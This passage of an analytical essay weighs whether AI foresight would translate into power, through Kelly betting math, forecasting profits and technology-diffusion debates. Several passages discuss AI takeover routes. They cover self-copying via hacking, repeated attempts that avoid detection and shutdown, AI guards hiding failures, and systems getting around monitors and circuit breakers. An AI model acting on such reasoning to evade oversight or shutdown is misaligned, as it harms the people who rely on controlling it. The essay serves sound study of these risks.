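Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could check whether market share went up. A superhuman strategy might have no simple rationale that the executive could check in this way. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that depend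 on an enormous tree of moves and replies, and a board of directors that hired such a program would have to obey it blindly for years before finding out whether it was right. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games.

Long plans are also harder to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts will succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts will, which leaves the system with hardly any successes to learn from. Since Barak and Edelman wrote, AI companies have made a lot of progress by training models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer quickly. Barak and Edelman had expected AI to do best on tasks of this kind.

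The Swedish data on careers are weaker evidence. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on army tests. Future doctors scored 1.2 above, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

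That doesn't follow if leadership also takes other qualities. Suppose success in business depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and the top 1% of people by their total become executives. They will average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though each point of intelligence helped them as much as a point of any other trait. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions get bigger.

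One commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, some twenty years before Grigori Perelman made it work. Another reader objected that wealth and technology keep growing, unlike the weather, which varies within a fixed range, so a planner who invests in growth can do well without foreseeing the details. Barak answered that a simple rule will capture this kind of growth about as well as a complicated one. He seems right about broad trends, since anyone could have extended the line of Moore's law in 1990. But that line would not have shown which computer companies to invest in.

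The most damaging reply is that a system with no advantage in long plans could rely on short ones, such as breaking into computers and running copies of itself on them. Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be very good at hacking, but they answer that people will also have AI and can use it to write software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks will fail. People would then depend on some AI systems to guard against others. Critics worry that this won't work if training teaches the guarding systems to hide their own failures.

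### Turning forecasts into money

In betting, we can calculate exactly how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens, and the market sells it at a price *m*. A bettor knows that the true chance is *p*, which is higher than *m*. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much the bettor should stake each time for his money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. The answer is a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of everything he has. A win then multiplies his money by *p*/*m*, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*), so the average growth in the logarithm of his wealth per bet is

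$$G = p\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

The right-hand side is the relative entropy between the two probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The growth rate of the bettor's money equals the amount by which his forecast is better than the market's.

If the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents, a bettor with $100 stakes $20 and ends up with either $120 or $80. *G* is about 0.020, and his wealth doubles about every 34 bets. At a price of 59 cents, *G* is about 0.0002, and doubling takes about 3,350 bets. The gap between the true chance and the price is a tenth as large, but his wealth grows only about a hundredth as fast, because *G* is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small. At that price, a fee of one cent per contract would eliminate his advantage.

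The Brier score depends on the same squared gap. Forecasting 60% instead of 50% on these questions improves the score by only 0.01, but that improvement is enough to double the bettor's money in 34 bets.

The bettor also has to know how good his forecasts are. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the price 50 cents, as before, but he believes the chance is 80%. He is right that the price is too low, but because he is overconfident, he will stake 60% of his money each time under Kelly's rule and lose half of it about every eight bets.

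How quickly bets settle also matters. A bettor who makes 34 bets one after another needs about a month if each takes a day to settle, and 34 years if each takes a year. He can shorten this by betting on many unrelated questions at once. Still, a forecaster who was equally good at long-range and short-range questions would usually get rich faster from the short-range ones. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that AI will be most useful where feedback is quick.

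On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the founder of Preseen told him its AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on public events. That is nearly 16 doublings, or one about every two weeks. Even with a large advantage, such as a 60% chance of winning bets priced at 50%, this would take around 540 bets made one after another, or two to three a day. A system that can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week could easily make that many. However, Alexander was more likely to hear about a success, because people whose systems lost the first $35 had less reason to tell him.

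Another seven months at the same rate would have turned the $2 million into more than $100 billion. Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again. He said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his system had already taken it, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left.

Kelly's formula assumes that the price stays the same however much the bettor buys. In a real market, his purchases push the price towards his forecast. Suppose his system finds 100 mispriced contracts a week and can make $500 on each before its purchases correct the price. He will earn $50,000 a week whether he has $100,000 or $2 million. His wealth grows exponentially while it is small, and then only by a fixed amount each week. His purchases also reveal what he knows, because anyone can see the new price.

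Stock markets are far bigger than Kalshi, so a good forecaster could make more money in them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that someone who knew substantially better than the stock market most of the time could get extremely rich extremely fast. They infer that practically nobody knows better that consistently. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from Bank of America, but that required being right about only one company. The founder of another AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system was beating the stock market by 25%, which Alexander says could be luck.

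Money is also just one kind of power. It can buy computers, laboratories and labor, but it can't always buy a government's permission or make a clinical trial finish sooner.

### Power without long foresight

On the route with ten forks, foresight was valuable because a wrong turn ended the trip. If a wrong turn means only a short walk back, someone with no foresight will arrive after about five wrong turns on average, and never more than ten. People have found many useful things this way. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without a theory of genetics, by keeping the seeds of the plants that did well.

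An AI system could make many more attempts than a person because it works fast and can run many copies of itself. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, even if nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. Bostrom adds that human conspirators must worry that others will betray them, whereas a single AI system working through many machines would not.

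This method works badly when failures have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and shuts the system down. The system's chance of succeeding before that happens falls to about 50%. A system with enough foresight to succeed on one attempt in ten would have a 92% chance. So foresight is worth most to a planner who must avoid detection or irreversible mistakes, and least to one who can experiment freely.

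Speed also reduces the need to look far ahead. A pinball player who could nudge the ball back on course after every bounce would only have to predict the next bounce. A reader commenting on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* points out that on some machines, skilled players can keep playing until the score gets too large for the software or they collapse from lack of sleep.

A remark that people attribute to the mathematician John von Neumann goes further: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." A pendulum shows how this can work. Nobody can balance one upside down by placing it carefully, because the slightest error makes it fall. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum will stay upright by itself. For a weight on a light rod of length *L*, the condition is

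$$a\omega > \sqrt{2gL}$$

where *a* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, *ω* is 2π times the number of shakes per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In other words, the pivot's top speed has to be greater than the speed of an object that has fallen the length of the rod. With a 20-centimeter rod and a pivot that moves one centimeter each way, about 32 shakes a second are enough. Shaking also works on a double pendulum, which otherwise swings chaotically. The motor needs no forecast, and it doesn't even need to detect where the pendulum is.

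Readers of Heninger and Johnson disagreed about how much this helps with chaotic systems in general. One called them "steerable", because someone who knows a system's state precisely can send it almost anywhere with tiny pushes. Another replied that someone who knew that much could predict the system anyway. Both have a point. Small pushes work if the planner can measure the results and correct them in time. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used repeated passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel, but they had an excellent theory of gravity and could track the spacecraft all the way. Von Neumann was reportedly talking about the weather, which nobody has learned to steer.

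People more often gain control by simplifying their surroundings than by forecasting them. A farmer who irrigates his fields has less need to forecast rain, and a factory owner who installs standard machines knows fairly well what they will do tomorrow. A superintelligence might likewise prefer to build automated factories, whose behavior it could predict, instead of forecasting what millions of people will do. This would avoid much of the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman rely on. However, the farmer needs a canal and the superintelligence needs land, materials and machines, so a planner must have some power before it can use this method.

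### How fast people put AI to use

Sotala doesn't rule out AI systems becoming dominant within days or weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects on society to take decades. This expectation doesn't depend on their view that AI will forecast no better than people do.

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, institutions and households. They say their argument for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. For example, if a technology takes five years to invent, five to turn into a reliable product and twenty to spread, instant invention would shorten the whole process from 30 years to 25.

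Developing products is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, because the mistakes a car makes while learning can kill people. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately at each company. Testing can mislead developers too. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

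Even a product that is free and available everywhere takes time to change how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Getting more out of a technology can require reorganizing the workplace, as factory owners found with electricity.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, answers these arguments. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve official software, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. An AI system that understands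 ordinary language fits into existing work much as a human assistant would, so people can start using it without waiting for their employers.

These figures date from 2025 or earlier and count everyone who uses AI, however little, so they don't refute the point about working hours. A better argument is that a few users matter more than the rest. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI and can put a new model to work on their own research at once. If that research led to a superintelligence, it could help remove the obstacles that slow everybody else down, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be that persuasive. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an argument about power.

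The AI Futures Project also argues that learning from experience doesn't have to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so self-driving cars took two decades because those systems learned inefficiently. This is a fair point about driving, but it applies less where each result takes a long time to appear, as with a drug's effects over ten years.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Few products have spread as fast as chatbots, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters had expected. But by July OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, only about a tenth of one percent of the world's economic output, and AI had not yet had a large effect on growth or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such small effects in the early years of an important technology. The AI Futures Project would expect them too,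 because it predicts that the dramatic changes will begin inside AI companies. How much AI speeds up those companies' research is therefore better evidence about the dispute than how many people have used a chatbot.

AI forecasting is a new product that people have to learn to use, and a correct forecast gives its owner little power over events if decision-makers ignore it. Alexander paid $8 for FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold, which took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters might have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Alexander expects financial firms and well-run businesses to adopt such systems quickly if they become better forecasters than people. He is more pessimistic about politics, because governments already adopt policies that no expert supports, and people often repeat false claims that they could check with an AI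 system in a moment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can limit how much power AI systems get. A company can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, but doubts they would hold back a much smarter system that was trying to get around them. Similarly, a good password protects someone from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service.

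### Combining foresight and diffusion

Strong foresight here means forecasting new technologies and people's reactions much better than the best humans can. Fast diffusion means that new technologies come into wide use within a few years.

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong foresight | The strong argument mostly succeeds. Whoever controls the system, or the system itself, can choose a distant goal and reach it before others can respond. Mistakes in the system's goals are most dangerous here. | The system knows early what will work but must wait for factories, approvals and customers. It is most valuable to governments and companies that already have the means to act. Others have time to copy or oppose them. |
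| Weak foresight | The world changes quickly, but nobody steers it for long. Power goes to those who can act, notice mistakes and adjust fastest. Accidents surprise the AI systems as well as people. | AI changes the world over decades, as electricity did. People can correct most mistakes as they appear, and long-range plans often fail, whoever makes them. |

Different fields can belong in different cells. In software, an AI system can test its ideas in seconds and distribute the result worldwide in a day. In power generation, it might foresee a better reactor and still wait ten years for somebody to build one. The two dimensions also affect each other. A system that could foresee what makes people reject a product could design one they would adopt sooner. Fast diffusion makes the future harder to foresee, because more people are using new tools to do things nobody has tried.
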